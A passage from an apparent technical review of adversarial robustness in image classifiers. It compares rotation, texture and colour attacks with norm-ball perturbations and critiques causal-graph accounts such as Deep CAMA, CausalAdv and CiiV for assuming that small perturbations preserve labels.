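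The attack succeeded every time against an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy, just as it did against an undefended one. Borji reports almost no correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to this attack, but nearly every network failed nearly every time, so resistance varied little and any correlation would be hard to detect.

### Internal features and final decisions

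Inside a network, adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect from the one on MNIST labels. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the features R(x), which are the values in the layer just before the class scores. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and altered the first to bring its features as close as possible to those of the second:

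minimize over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With an ordinary network, the altered photograph had nearly the same features as x₂ but still looked like x₁, whereas with an adversarially trained network it came to look like x₂. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of δ, they could closely match x₂'s features in the robust network only if the limit was much larger than the radius used in training. Robust networks are therefore less likely to give very different pictures the same features.

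On MNIST, however, networks trained with larger radii missed more changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues consider the two findings compatible because their own concerns final labels within a bounded distance. A network can give two images the same label even when their features are very different, although identical features always produce the same label.

For example, suppose one feature measures how dark the bar at the top of a handwritten 1 is, and the network predicts "7" only if this value exceeds 0.5. A bar of darkness 0.3 changes the feature, so the network still has information about the bar, but the prediction remains "1". Adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 requires the prediction, but not the feature, to stay the same.

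Engstrom and colleagues judged their images by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested similar images on people, with about 20 participants in each experiment. The researchers started from noise and adjusted it until its values at a chosen layer of a network matched those of a photograph. Participants classified each image as one of 16 kinds of object. When the match was at a late layer of an ordinary network, participants' recognition fell almost to chance.

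Adversarial training made the images easier to recognize, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognized late-layer images less well than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, greater robustness didn't reliably improve recognition (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness produces the benefit.

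The results also depend on how researchers generate the images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that different loss functions for matching the features can lead to very different conclusions about the same networks.

Some of the excess invariance seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that the images people struggled to recognize were usually ones that other networks also recognized poorly. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), images matched to a late layer of a single network were unrecognizable, but images matched to several convolutional networks at once could look natural.

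## Large style changes that leave content intact

The networks in the previous experiments kept their predictions while the content of the picture changed. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its prediction when someone moves a digit, repaints an object or recolours a photograph. These changes take an image far outside any usual norm ball, but people still give it the same label.

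### Rotation and translation

Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical bar of full ink, 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide. Moving it one pixel to the right blanks 20 pixels on its left edge and fills 20 on its right. This is a change of 40 in ℓ0, about 6.3 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, the largest ℓ∞ change possible. The shift changes more pixels than the ℓ0 attack of Jacobsen and colleagues did on average, and its ℓ2 size is more than twice the distance between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9. A real digit has softer edges, which reduces these distances somewhat, but the shifted digit is still well outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3.

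Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested whether small rotations and shifts could fool a classifier. Their attack moves the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The angle θ could be up to 30° in either direction, and the shifts δu and δv up to about 10% of the image's width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With only three numbers to choose, the researchers could try every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 versions of each image. In the table, "worst case" is the share of images that the network labelled correctly in all 775 versions. "Worst-of-10" training applies ten random transformations to each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

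| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Random transformation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
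| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Norm-ball training gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and reduced robustness on MNIST, mainly to shifts. Under shifts alone, worst-case accuracy on MNIST was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the adversarially trained one. The two networks scored about the same under rotations alone.

Rotating an image can push its corners out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because part of the picture was missing. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

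They also found that the usual attack on a network, following the gradient of the loss, works badly here. On CIFAR-10, it left the ordinary network with 62.7% accuracy, whereas trying every combination left it with 2.8%. A researcher who used only gradient attacks would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

Methods designed for these transformations help much more than methods based on the norm ball. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks with rotation built into their architecture were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* reports that penalizing a network when its output changes under the worst transformation reduced errors on transformed CIFAR-10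 images by 20% in relative terms and worked better than building symmetry into the network.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer et al., 2026) tested recent vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, by showing them two images and asking whether rotating the first would produce the second. GPT-5.2 recognized 99% of rotated photographs, 85% of rotated sketches and 70% of rotated handwritten characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 85%, 73% and 55%. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B recognized only 29% of the photographs. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

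These scores do not show that the models mislabel rotated objects. The question requires a model to identify the change in style, while the causal rule only requires it to give the same label before and after. The models did better when Qiu and colleagues asked whether two images contained the same object. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. Many models could read text in an upside-down image, but when they saw only the upright image, they almost never predicted correctly how the text would read after rotation. Neither study searched for the worst angle, so the results are not comparable with those of Engstrom and colleagues.

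### Rotation invariance and norm-ball robustness

Training on rotated images can teach a network to ignore rotation. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how this affects its robustness within an ℓ∞ ball. They trained networks on images rotated by random angles up to a set maximum, then attacked them on unrotated test images. On MNIST, a network trained with rotations of up to 60° kept more than 80% accuracy at ε = 0.3. When the maximum was 180°, robustness fell by more than 50% at an ε of only 0.1. Conversely, networks adversarially trained with larger radii changed their predictions more often when the images were rotated.

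The figure of 80% is hard to reconcile with other work, because this network had no adversarial training and the ordinary network tested by Rauter and colleagues got every digit wrong at the same ε. The attack may have been weaker than its ε suggests, perhaps because Kamath and colleagues normalized the data. Another problem with the comparison is that an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so training on rotations of up to 180° gives the network contradictory labels for these digits. This may account for some of the lost robustness.

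Rotating a photograph usually leaves its content intact, since an upside-down frog is still a frog. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), report all three kinds of accuracy for one type of network on CIFAR-10. "Attacked" means perturbed by up to 8/255, and "rotated" means turned by a random angle of up to 180° in either direction.

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Rotated |
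|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary, with rotated images | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial, then rotated images only | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotated images, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding rotated images to adversarial training raised accuracy on rotated images by about 21 percentage points, but lowered robust accuracy by 12 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 25. Robust accuracy was 56% of accuracy on unaltered images before the change and 60% after it, so the network mainly became worse at recognizing images rather than easier to fool on the ones it recognized. Adversarial training alone changed accuracy on rotated images by less than a point, so the table gives little evidence that it reduces accuracy on rotated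 images.

The method in the last row gradually increases both the rotation range and ε during training. It did better in all three columns than training with both at their maximum from the start. At least part of the tradeoff therefore comes from how the networks learn, although the gradual method still fell well short of the best score for each kind of robustness.

The proof in the 2020 paper doesn't establish a tradeoff either. It adapts the problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. To imitate a rotation, it swaps pairs of weak features half the time. Each swap reverses their relation to the label, so the random swapping leaves the weak features with no information, and no classifier can be more accurate than the strong feature alone. The theorem rules out exceeding that accuracy under both rotation and attack, but rotation alone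 already makes this impossible. The 2021 paper uses a different construction, in which the weak features remain informative after each rotation.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a clearer reason to expect a conflict between robustness to shifts and robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. In its setting, a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A network can withstand such shifts by ignoring all 49 positions and relying on the many weak features elsewhere, but an ℓ∞ attacker can then fool it by changing every weak feature slightly.

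In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) give an example with two 28 × 28 images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background, where grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. A linear classifier that ignores the dot's position must give every pixel the same weight, so it can only use the average brightness. Darkening each pixel by slightly more than 1/784, an ℓ2 change of only 0.036, makes it mistake the white dot for the black one. Singla and colleagues prove that very wide shift-invariant networks learn a linear boundary like this in some simple cases.

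A classifier can be shift invariant without having this weakness, though. For example, it could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and check whether the sum is positive. It would still ignore the dot's position, but fooling it would take an ℓ2 change of about 0.71.

### Texture replacement

Replacing an object's texture leaves its outline intact. The standard test uses style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another and can, for example, give a keyboard the skin of an elephant. If this changes the values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a root mean square of 0.25, the ℓ2 distance is 97, about three quarters of the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs.

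The test has 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one class with the texture of another. The score, called shape bias, is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report a shape bias of 96% for people and 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The vision-language models they tested mostly scored between 53% and 74% when choosing from a list of classes. Many of these models use CLIP's image encoder, which scored about 60% on its own. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy.

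*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide the training of image classifiers makes them rely less on texture and more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models rely more on shape than conventional networks do, and that the results vary greatly between object classes.

However, the score can be misleading because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model naming the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet networks choose from all their usual classes, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers were neither. People also struggled with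 the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Kim and colleagues built a new test that shows shapes and textures separately, using classes that people recognize easily. On the old test, 12 ResNet-50s adversarially trained on norm-bounded perturbations had a significantly higher shape bias than the baseline, which suggests that the training helped. On the new test, there was no significant difference, and the networks had not become better at using either cue. The researchers had expected adversarial training to have no effect and treated this result as evidence that their test works, so it is not fully independent confirmation that the training has no effect, but it does show that the apparent benefit depends on which test is used.

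### Colour and lighting

A simple recolouring attack shifts each pixel's hue and saturation and leaves its brightness unchanged. Shifting the hue of a dull red, with red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), can turn it into a dull green, (0.3, 0.6, 0.3). If every pixel of a 224 × 224 image changes this way, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 95 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3. The usual ℓ∞ radius for ImageNet networks is about 4/255, or 0.016.

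Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran this attack (SemAdv) and two others on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. They targeted a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained at 4/255 and had classified every unaltered photograph correctly. SemAdv fooled the model on 14% of the photographs. cAdv, which recolours parts of the picture with a colourization network, fooled it on 31%, and Natural Color Fool (NCF), which picks colours for each region from a library of real scenes, fooled it on 92%. The researchers did not run the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, so the results do not show whether adversarial training helped, but any protection it gave was clearly far from complete.

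SemAdv keeps brightness fixed, so its results do not cover lighting. Lighting can change pixels just as much. Halving the light in a photograph changes a pixel value of 0.8 by 0.4, about 25 times the 4/255 radius.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Recoloured photographs that fool a network are unrestricted adversarial examples if they keep their meaning, since no norm limits the change. The demand that meaning be preserved then has to do the work of the norm ball, and someone has to check it. Fazlija and colleagues give a definition based on P_H(y | x), the distribution of labels that people give to image x. They start from an image with one correct label, which the model f gets right. An altered version x′ qualifies if it meets three conditions:

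1. The label people give most often is the same for x′ as for x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label from that one.
3. When people rate how real the images look, the average for altered images is within a tolerance Δ of the average for real ones.

The first condition depends only on the most common label. Suppose 95% of people call the original picture a cat, but after the attack 40% call the altered picture a cat, 35% a dog and the rest something else. The altered picture still meets the condition, even though most people no longer see a cat.

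The definition also requires an original image to compare against, and some attacks don't have one. For example, in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate adversarial images from a text description alone, for use in tests that tell people from bots.

The procedure for testing the third condition is also called SCOOTER. Participants recruited online first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they could spot altered images. They then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. The 346 people who completed the study each rated images from one of six attacks. Three attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, a kind of image generator.

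The researchers used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two sets of images look equally real. An attack passes the equivalence test only if there is good evidence that the average ratings differ by no more than 0.2.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the network | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
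| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six failed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the limit. However, the participants were unusually alert because they knew that some images were altered and had been instructed to count unnatural colours as a modification. Someone who came across one of these pictures by chance might not notice anything.

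The study does not measure how often the attacks preserved meaning, which is the first condition. Participants judged whether an image looked modified but were not asked what it showed. ACA may not always preserve meaning, since Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. The colour attacks may do better, since a photograph can have an obvious red tint and still clearly show a dog.

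If a red tint stops a network from recognizing a dog, the causal rule counts this as a failure whether or not anyone can see the tint. The third condition of the SCOOTER definition, however, disqualifies the image if the tint is visible.

Automatic measures of image quality could not replace the participants. A combined score from eight such measures ranked NCF best, although its images were the easiest for people to detect. TOPIQ, the measure that came closest to people's ratings, rarely correlated with them above 0.3 on individual images. Several of the measures compare neural network features instead of pixels, so replacing pixel distance is not enough to match human judgement.

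### When style becomes content

One photograph on which all six attacks succeeded shows a green lizard, which is also the name of its ImageNet class. NCF gave the picture a strong red colouring. If the lizard itself is no longer green, its original label may be wrong, and the network may be correct not to predict that label.

Whether colour counts as style or content depends on the task, as with the bananas sorted by kind or by ripeness. Colour doesn't affect which digit someone wrote, but it can distinguish a lemon from a lime. If the only labels are "citrus" and "not citrus", turning a lime yellow changes only its style.

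Texture can also be style for some classes and content for others. People recognize half of the 20 classes that Kim and colleagues chose for their test, including strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture. A clock covered in elephant skin is still a clock, but brain coral with a smooth surface may no longer be recognizable as brain coral. A network that relies on texture to identify classes like these is using content.

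Whether rotation leaves content intact depends on the task and the angle. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) notes that a classifier of skin lesions should ignore rotation completely, while a classifier of ordinary photographs doesn't have to, because they have a natural orientation. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when it leans by 20°, but not when it is upside down. Anyone who lists rotation as a style variable therefore also has to specify the range of angles allowed. Lighting changes need a limit too, because a photograph that is dark enough shows nothing.

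Limits on style changes, like a choice of ε, can be too narrow for one image and too wide for another. A handwritten 0 is still a 0 at any angle, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. However, people can judge directly how far a digit can lean before it becomes hard to read. Pixel distance is harder to judge, because a distance of 6.3 could come from moving a 1 slightly to the right or from changing it into a 7.

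## How causal accounts bring in the norm ball

A causal model can include rotation, texture and colour as variables, so a causal account of robustness could directly permit changes to them, within limits set by human judgment. Most published accounts instead use a graph in which content determines the label, then train or test models on perturbations from a norm ball. All of them depend on the assumption that a small perturbation leaves content unchanged, but this assumption enters at a different step in each.

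### Deep CAMA: noise as a manipulation

Zhang, Zhang and Li built Deep CAMA (causal manipulation augmented model) on a graph in which an image X has three kinds of cause: the label Y, the variables M that someone can manipulate, and all other causes Z. For handwritten digits, Y is the digit, M includes rotation and shifts, and Z includes the writer's personal style. Y corresponds to content, and M and Z together correspond to style.

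A valid attack is an intervention on M. The attacker gives M a new value, Y and Z stay fixed, and the same mechanism produces the new image. Interventions on Y aren't valid attacks because they change the right answer, and by definition the attacker can't change Z. This definition permits fewer changes than the general causal rule, which allows a change to any style variable, but it preserves the label for the same reason.

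The paper brings in the norm ball by classing ordinary adversarial attacks as one type of intervention on M. We can check that a shift leaves Y unchanged by looking at the shifted digit. But an arbitrary perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel may change Y, since the grey bar that turns a 1 into a 7 is within that limit. If M includes all such perturbations, the bar counts as a manipulation and the picture is still labelled a 1.

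Zhang, Zhang and Li treat norm-bounded attacks as interventions on M in their theory and use them to test the model in their experiments. When they present the experiments, they acknowledge that these attacks are not guaranteed to be valid under their definition, because the attacker uses the label to choose the noise and may change the true class. In their conclusion, they write that the design excludes attacks that depend on both the label and the network under attack, which puts the attacks they tested out of scope.

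The important question is whether the new image still shows Y, not whether the change depends on the label. Turning every digit upside down doesn't use the label but still changes 6s into 9s, while choosing a different small shift for each class uses the label and does no harm. The graph contains no variable for whether the new image still shows Y.

### How Deep CAMA predicts

Deep CAMA is a generative classifier. It learns how each label gives rise to images, then looks for the label that best explains the image in front of it. Its probability model is

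p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x | y, z, m).

During training on clean images, M stays fixed at 0. Given a new image x*, one network guesses the manipulation m from the image alone. A second network proposes K values of z for each class c, and the score for that class is

score(c) = log Σₖ [ p(x* | y_c, zₖ, m) p(y_c) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x*, y_c, m) ].

A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Each term measures how well class c, writing style zₖ and manipulation m account for the pixels. Dividing by q, the probability that the second network proposes zₖ, corrects for the network proposing likely values more often. If the image is a 3 shifted to the right, a good estimate of m accounts for the shift, and the class "3" then fits better than the others.

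The choice of M also affects which label the rule favours. A 1 with a grey bar could be a lightly written 7 or a 1 with a bar-shaped manipulation. A model whose M can only shift and rotate digits has to favour the 7. The more freely M can produce arbitrary perturbations, the more easily the model can attribute the bar to M and answer "1", which is an invariance error.

The model can also adapt at test time, using unlabeled manipulated images. It updates the parts of the network that depend on M and keeps fixed the parts that describe how Y and Z affect the image.

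Before this fine-tuning, Deep CAMA did slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted MNIST digits, and afterward it did clearly better. For vertical shifts, fine-tuning on 1% of the manipulated test images was enough. Training an ordinary network on shifts in one direction made it worse at shifts in the other, but this did not happen with Deep CAMA. These results support the causal approach without relying on the norm ball.

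The results on adversarial noise are harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhang and Li used two attacks, FGSM (Goodfellow's single step) and PGD (the repeated version used in adversarial training). On MNIST, Deep CAMA was significantly more robust to both attacks than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20% to 40% in accuracy. But they fine-tuned on all of the attacked test images, and they treated every original label as correct when scoring.

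In a two-class test on airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, Deep CAMA labelled 88.85% of the clean images correctly, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network. Fine-tuning mostly added 5% to 8% to its accuracy on attacked images, but this was measured on the same images before and after, so the attacker had no chance to respond to the updated model. A PGD attack with ε = 0.2 still defeated it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51/255, well above the 32/255 at which attacks on robust networks often change what a CIFAR-10 image shows. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable for the altered images.

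### Labels that come before the data

One experiment in the Deep CAMA paper avoids the difficulty. Zhang, Zhang and Li generated 1,000 records of synthetic measurements from a known causal graph, in which some variables cause Y and others are effects of Y. The attacker could alter the effects, or other causes of those effects, but not Y or its causes. Deep CAMA again did much better than an ordinary network.

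When the label is a patient's illness, an attack on the recorded data cannot change it, however large the attack is, because a patient whose temperature is recorded wrongly still has the same illness. A photograph's label can change if it means what people see in the photograph, since altering the picture can alter what they see. Deep CAMA uses the same arrow from Y to X in both settings, but the arrow determines the correct answer after an attack only in the medical one.

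The researchers also gave the model a partly wrong graph, by treating some effects of Y as causes of other effects. The model stayed more robust than the ordinary network when the mistake was small and lost its advantage as the mistake grew. This experiment tested errors about recorded variables, but did not test whether pixel noise belongs in M.

In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) explicitly define M as adversarial perturbations, the case that Zhang, Zhang and Li had excluded. They note that an attacker computes M from the label, the image and the network's parameters, yet their probability model keeps the product p(m) p(z) p(y), in which M and Y are independent.

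Zhao and colleagues report that Deep CAMA correctly classified fewer than half of the clean images on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Their own model adds features from a pre-trained network, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under PGD was over 80% at ε = 0.05 and 50% at ε = 0.1. They limited ε to 0.2 so that the altered images would look similar to the originals. However, they used both FGSM and a PGD attack measured in ℓ2, and the same limit can't guarantee similarity under both. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 means a change of 51/255 per value under FGSM but less than 1/255 under PGD if the change is spread evenly.

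### CausalAdv: a variable for the perturbation

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, give the perturbation a variable of its own, E. Their graph has these arrows:

- C → Y, because content fixes the label
- C → X ← S, because content and style produce the natural image
- X, Y, θ → E, because the attacker uses the image, its label and the parameters θ of the network under attack
- X, E → X̃, because the perturbed image X̃ is the natural image plus the perturbation

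Setting E to 0 gives ordinary data. To represent an attack, they replace the mechanism for E with one that increases the network's loss as much as possible:

E_adv = argmax over E′ in B of loss(h(X + E′; θ), Y)

Here h is the classifier and B is "a set of valid perturbations". In the experiments, B is an ℓ∞ ball.

The graph treats content and style as independent, but they become dependent once the image is known. Suppose a pixel's darkness is the sum of ink (0 or 1) and shadow (0 or 1). Shadow alone says nothing about ink. If the darkness is 1 and there is no shadow, however, there must be ink. Style therefore carries information about the label when the image is given, and Zhang, Gong and colleagues expand the label's probability over styles to show it:

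P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) P(Y | X, s)

P_θ(Y | X̃) = Σₛ P_θ(s | X̃) P_θ(Y | X̃, s)

The first factor gives the likely styles of the image, and the second gives the likely labels once both the image and a style are known. They argue that the attacker may not modify style and that drastic style changes, such as a new texture, rarely occur because perturbations must be imperceptible. This leaves the second factor, so they conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely too heavily on spurious correlations between labels and style.

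Suppose natural images with a certain appearance come in two equally likely styles, and 90% of those in the first style and 70% of those in the second are cats, or 80% overall. An attacker then produces many images with the same appearance from photographs of dogs, and the shares of cats fall to 30% and 10%, or 20% overall. The two styles are still equally likely, so the second factor accounts for the entire drop. This would be true whether the attacker had added noise that people ignore or had made the dogs look like cats, so the decomposition can't be used to distinguish the two attacks.

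"Spurious" also means something different here than in the cow and grass example, where grass predicts cows in the data even before anyone looks at a particular picture. In the CausalAdv graph, style and content are independent and become correlated only given the image, as shadow and ink do in the ink example. Using that correlation isn't necessarily a mistake. A good classifier should take shadow into account when it decides whether a dark pixel is ink.

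### The training objective

The method tries to make the perturbed data resemble the natural data, both overall and for each style. With d as a distance between probability distributions, it minimizes

d(P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃)) + λ · average over s of d(P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s)).

Neither distribution of the perturbed data is available directly, so the method trains on four ordinary classification losses instead:

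loss(h(X + E_adv), Y) + γ loss(h(X), Y) + λ [ loss(g(s(X + E_adv)), Y) + β loss(g(s(X)), Y) ]

The function s(·) estimates style from an image, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from that estimate. When γ and λ are 0, only the first term remains, which is standard adversarial training. The terms that contain E_adv compare predictions for a perturbed image with Y, the label of the image before the perturbation. The causal objective therefore reuses the original label for the perturbed image, as adversarial training has always done.

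The method estimates style without being told which features are style. It treats the linear function that computes class scores from the network's internal features as content, then builds a second linear function of those features whose outputs are uncorrelated with the first's. These outputs, with some Gaussian noise added, are the style estimate. "Style" therefore means whatever the class scores leave out, which is not guaranteed to be free of content. In the invertible network that Jacobsen and colleagues studied, the information left out of the class scores determined which object the picture showed.

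### Why the graph keeps the old label

An intervention in a causal graph can change only variables downstream of it. The only variable downstream of E is X̃. Content, style and the label are upstream, so no value of E can change them, with or without a norm limit.

Suppose someone writes a 3. The content C and the label Y are both 3, the style S is a certain slant and pen, and X is the resulting image. An attacker then fades the upper right stroke and draws a grey one on the upper left, and people now read the digit as a 5. In the graph, C and Y are still 3, and they would be even if the perturbation E were so large that it replaced the image with a scan of another person's 5.

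The graph is right if Y means what the writer wrote, since no later alteration can change that. A bank that receives a forged cheque, for example, wants to know the original amount. But a classifier receives only X̃, and if the same image could just as well be an unaltered 5, it cannot recover the 3. Counting its answer as an error is then a poor measure of how well it recognizes digits.

If Y is supposed to be what the image shows, the graph lacks an arrow. The perturbed image has its own label, Ỹ = O(X̃), where O is the labelling oracle, and Ỹ lies downstream of E. An intervention on E can now change the label. To rule this out, one has to assume

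O(X + E) = O(X) for every E in B,

which is exactly the assumption behind the norm ball. The causal graph does not supply a reason to believe it. It only makes the assumption harder to notice, because the variable that could violate it is missing.

### Whether imperceptible changes are changes of style

Outside the graph, Zhang, Gong and colleagues attribute the difference between natural and adversarial images to nuisance factors, a term they also use for style. They think this is reasonable because perturbations are usually imperceptible and don't affect people's decisions. They add that if the task-relevant factors had changed, both people and networks would have changed their answers.

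The last step fails for invariance-based examples, where people's answers change but the network's prediction doesn't. A researcher who looks only for changed predictions will miss these cases, and so will find no evidence against the claim that content stayed the same.

The argument also depends on ε. It fairly describes most photographs at ε = 8/255, but at 0.3 on MNIST, an attacker can turn the whole black background dark grey or cover it with grey stripes. Most people would call that a new background, which is a change of style. In the graph, S hasn't changed, because the stripes came from E, even though writing on striped paper could have produced the same pixels. The graph distinguishes E from S by how the change came about, which neither a classifier nor a person can tell from the image.

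This also makes the paper's two descriptions hard to reconcile. If the difference lies in nuisance factors, style has changed. If the attacker may not modify style, the difference must lie elsewhere, and E is then a third kind of cause that the division into content and style does not cover.

### CausalAdv on MNIST at ε = 0.3

CausalAdv has two versions. CausalAdv-M adds the style terms to standard adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T adds them to TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. The CIFAR-10 column uses AutoAttack and a larger network.

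| Training | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 95.75% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 96.37% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 96.55% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 96.72% | 54.09% |

The style terms helped in every comparison, by up to 0.62 percentage points on MNIST and about 2 on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that they are worth adding to the loss, but weaker evidence for the causal explanation, since an extra classifier trained on the leftover features might help for some other reason.

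CausalAdv's 96.37% on MNIST is the share of its answers that matched the digit's original label. At the same radius, people gave new labels to 21% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 26% of those Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. These rates don't show how many of the answers counted as correct were wrong, because PGD looks for a change that raises the network's loss, whereas the other attacks built a digit of a different class without using the network. PGD's images may nearly all have shown the original digit.

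The comparison is stronger if CausalAdv-M really does keep the original label everywhere in the ball for 96.37% of digits. If 26% of the balls also contain an image that people relabel, at least 22% of digits must fall in both groups, and for each of those the network gives some image a label that people reject. The 26% comes from a small sample, but it is also a lower bound.

The first supposition is the doubtful one, because a stronger attack might lower the 96.37% figure and the network might change its answer exactly where people do. Running the handmade digits through the network would settle this. The MNIST results in *CausalAdv* come from FGSM, PGD and a third attack of the same kind, all scored against the original labels.

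### Unchanged content as a condition

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, attribute adversarial errors to a confounder, a pattern that influences the image and is also associated with the label, such as the number of vertical edges in pictures of the digit 1. They explicitly assume that a valid perturbation must leave the image's causal effect on the prediction unchanged. They call any perturbation that changes the picture's meaning "poisoning" and exclude it from their scope, citing Tramèr and colleagues.

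Under that condition, the attacker's aim becomes

maximize over δ: P(ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(ŷ | do(X = x + δ)),

where ŷ is the wrong label and "do" marks the effect of setting the image by intervention, free of the confounder. As the second term cannot change, any success must come from the confounder. The conclusion follows, but only for perturbations that meet the condition.

To remove the confounder's influence, Tang and colleagues use an instrumental variable, one that affects the prediction only through the image and is independent of the confounder. Theirs is a mask that samples the image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, as the retina does. In a linear model, comparing two masks cancels the confounder:

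y₁ − y₂ = w (x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two masked images, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs, and w is the causal effect. The method, CiiV, trains a network so that its features grow in proportion to how much of the image a mask covers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 43.23% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, about the same as standard adversarial training (43.18%). The two together reached 54.21%.

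Those tests use the standard balls, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, without checking that each perturbation meets the condition, and there are signs that some may not. Tang and colleagues report that fooling their trained network requires perturbations that erase structural patterns in the picture, which they reasonably present as evidence that the network has learned causal features. But a perturbation that erases an object's structure is poisoning by their own definition, and when this happens within the tested radius, the benchmark still records it as an error.

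They state that the condition must eventually fail. When they raised ε to 96/255, every defence's accuracy fell to zero or to the level of random guessing, and they argue that no valid defence should withstand an attacker who can erase all the causal features.

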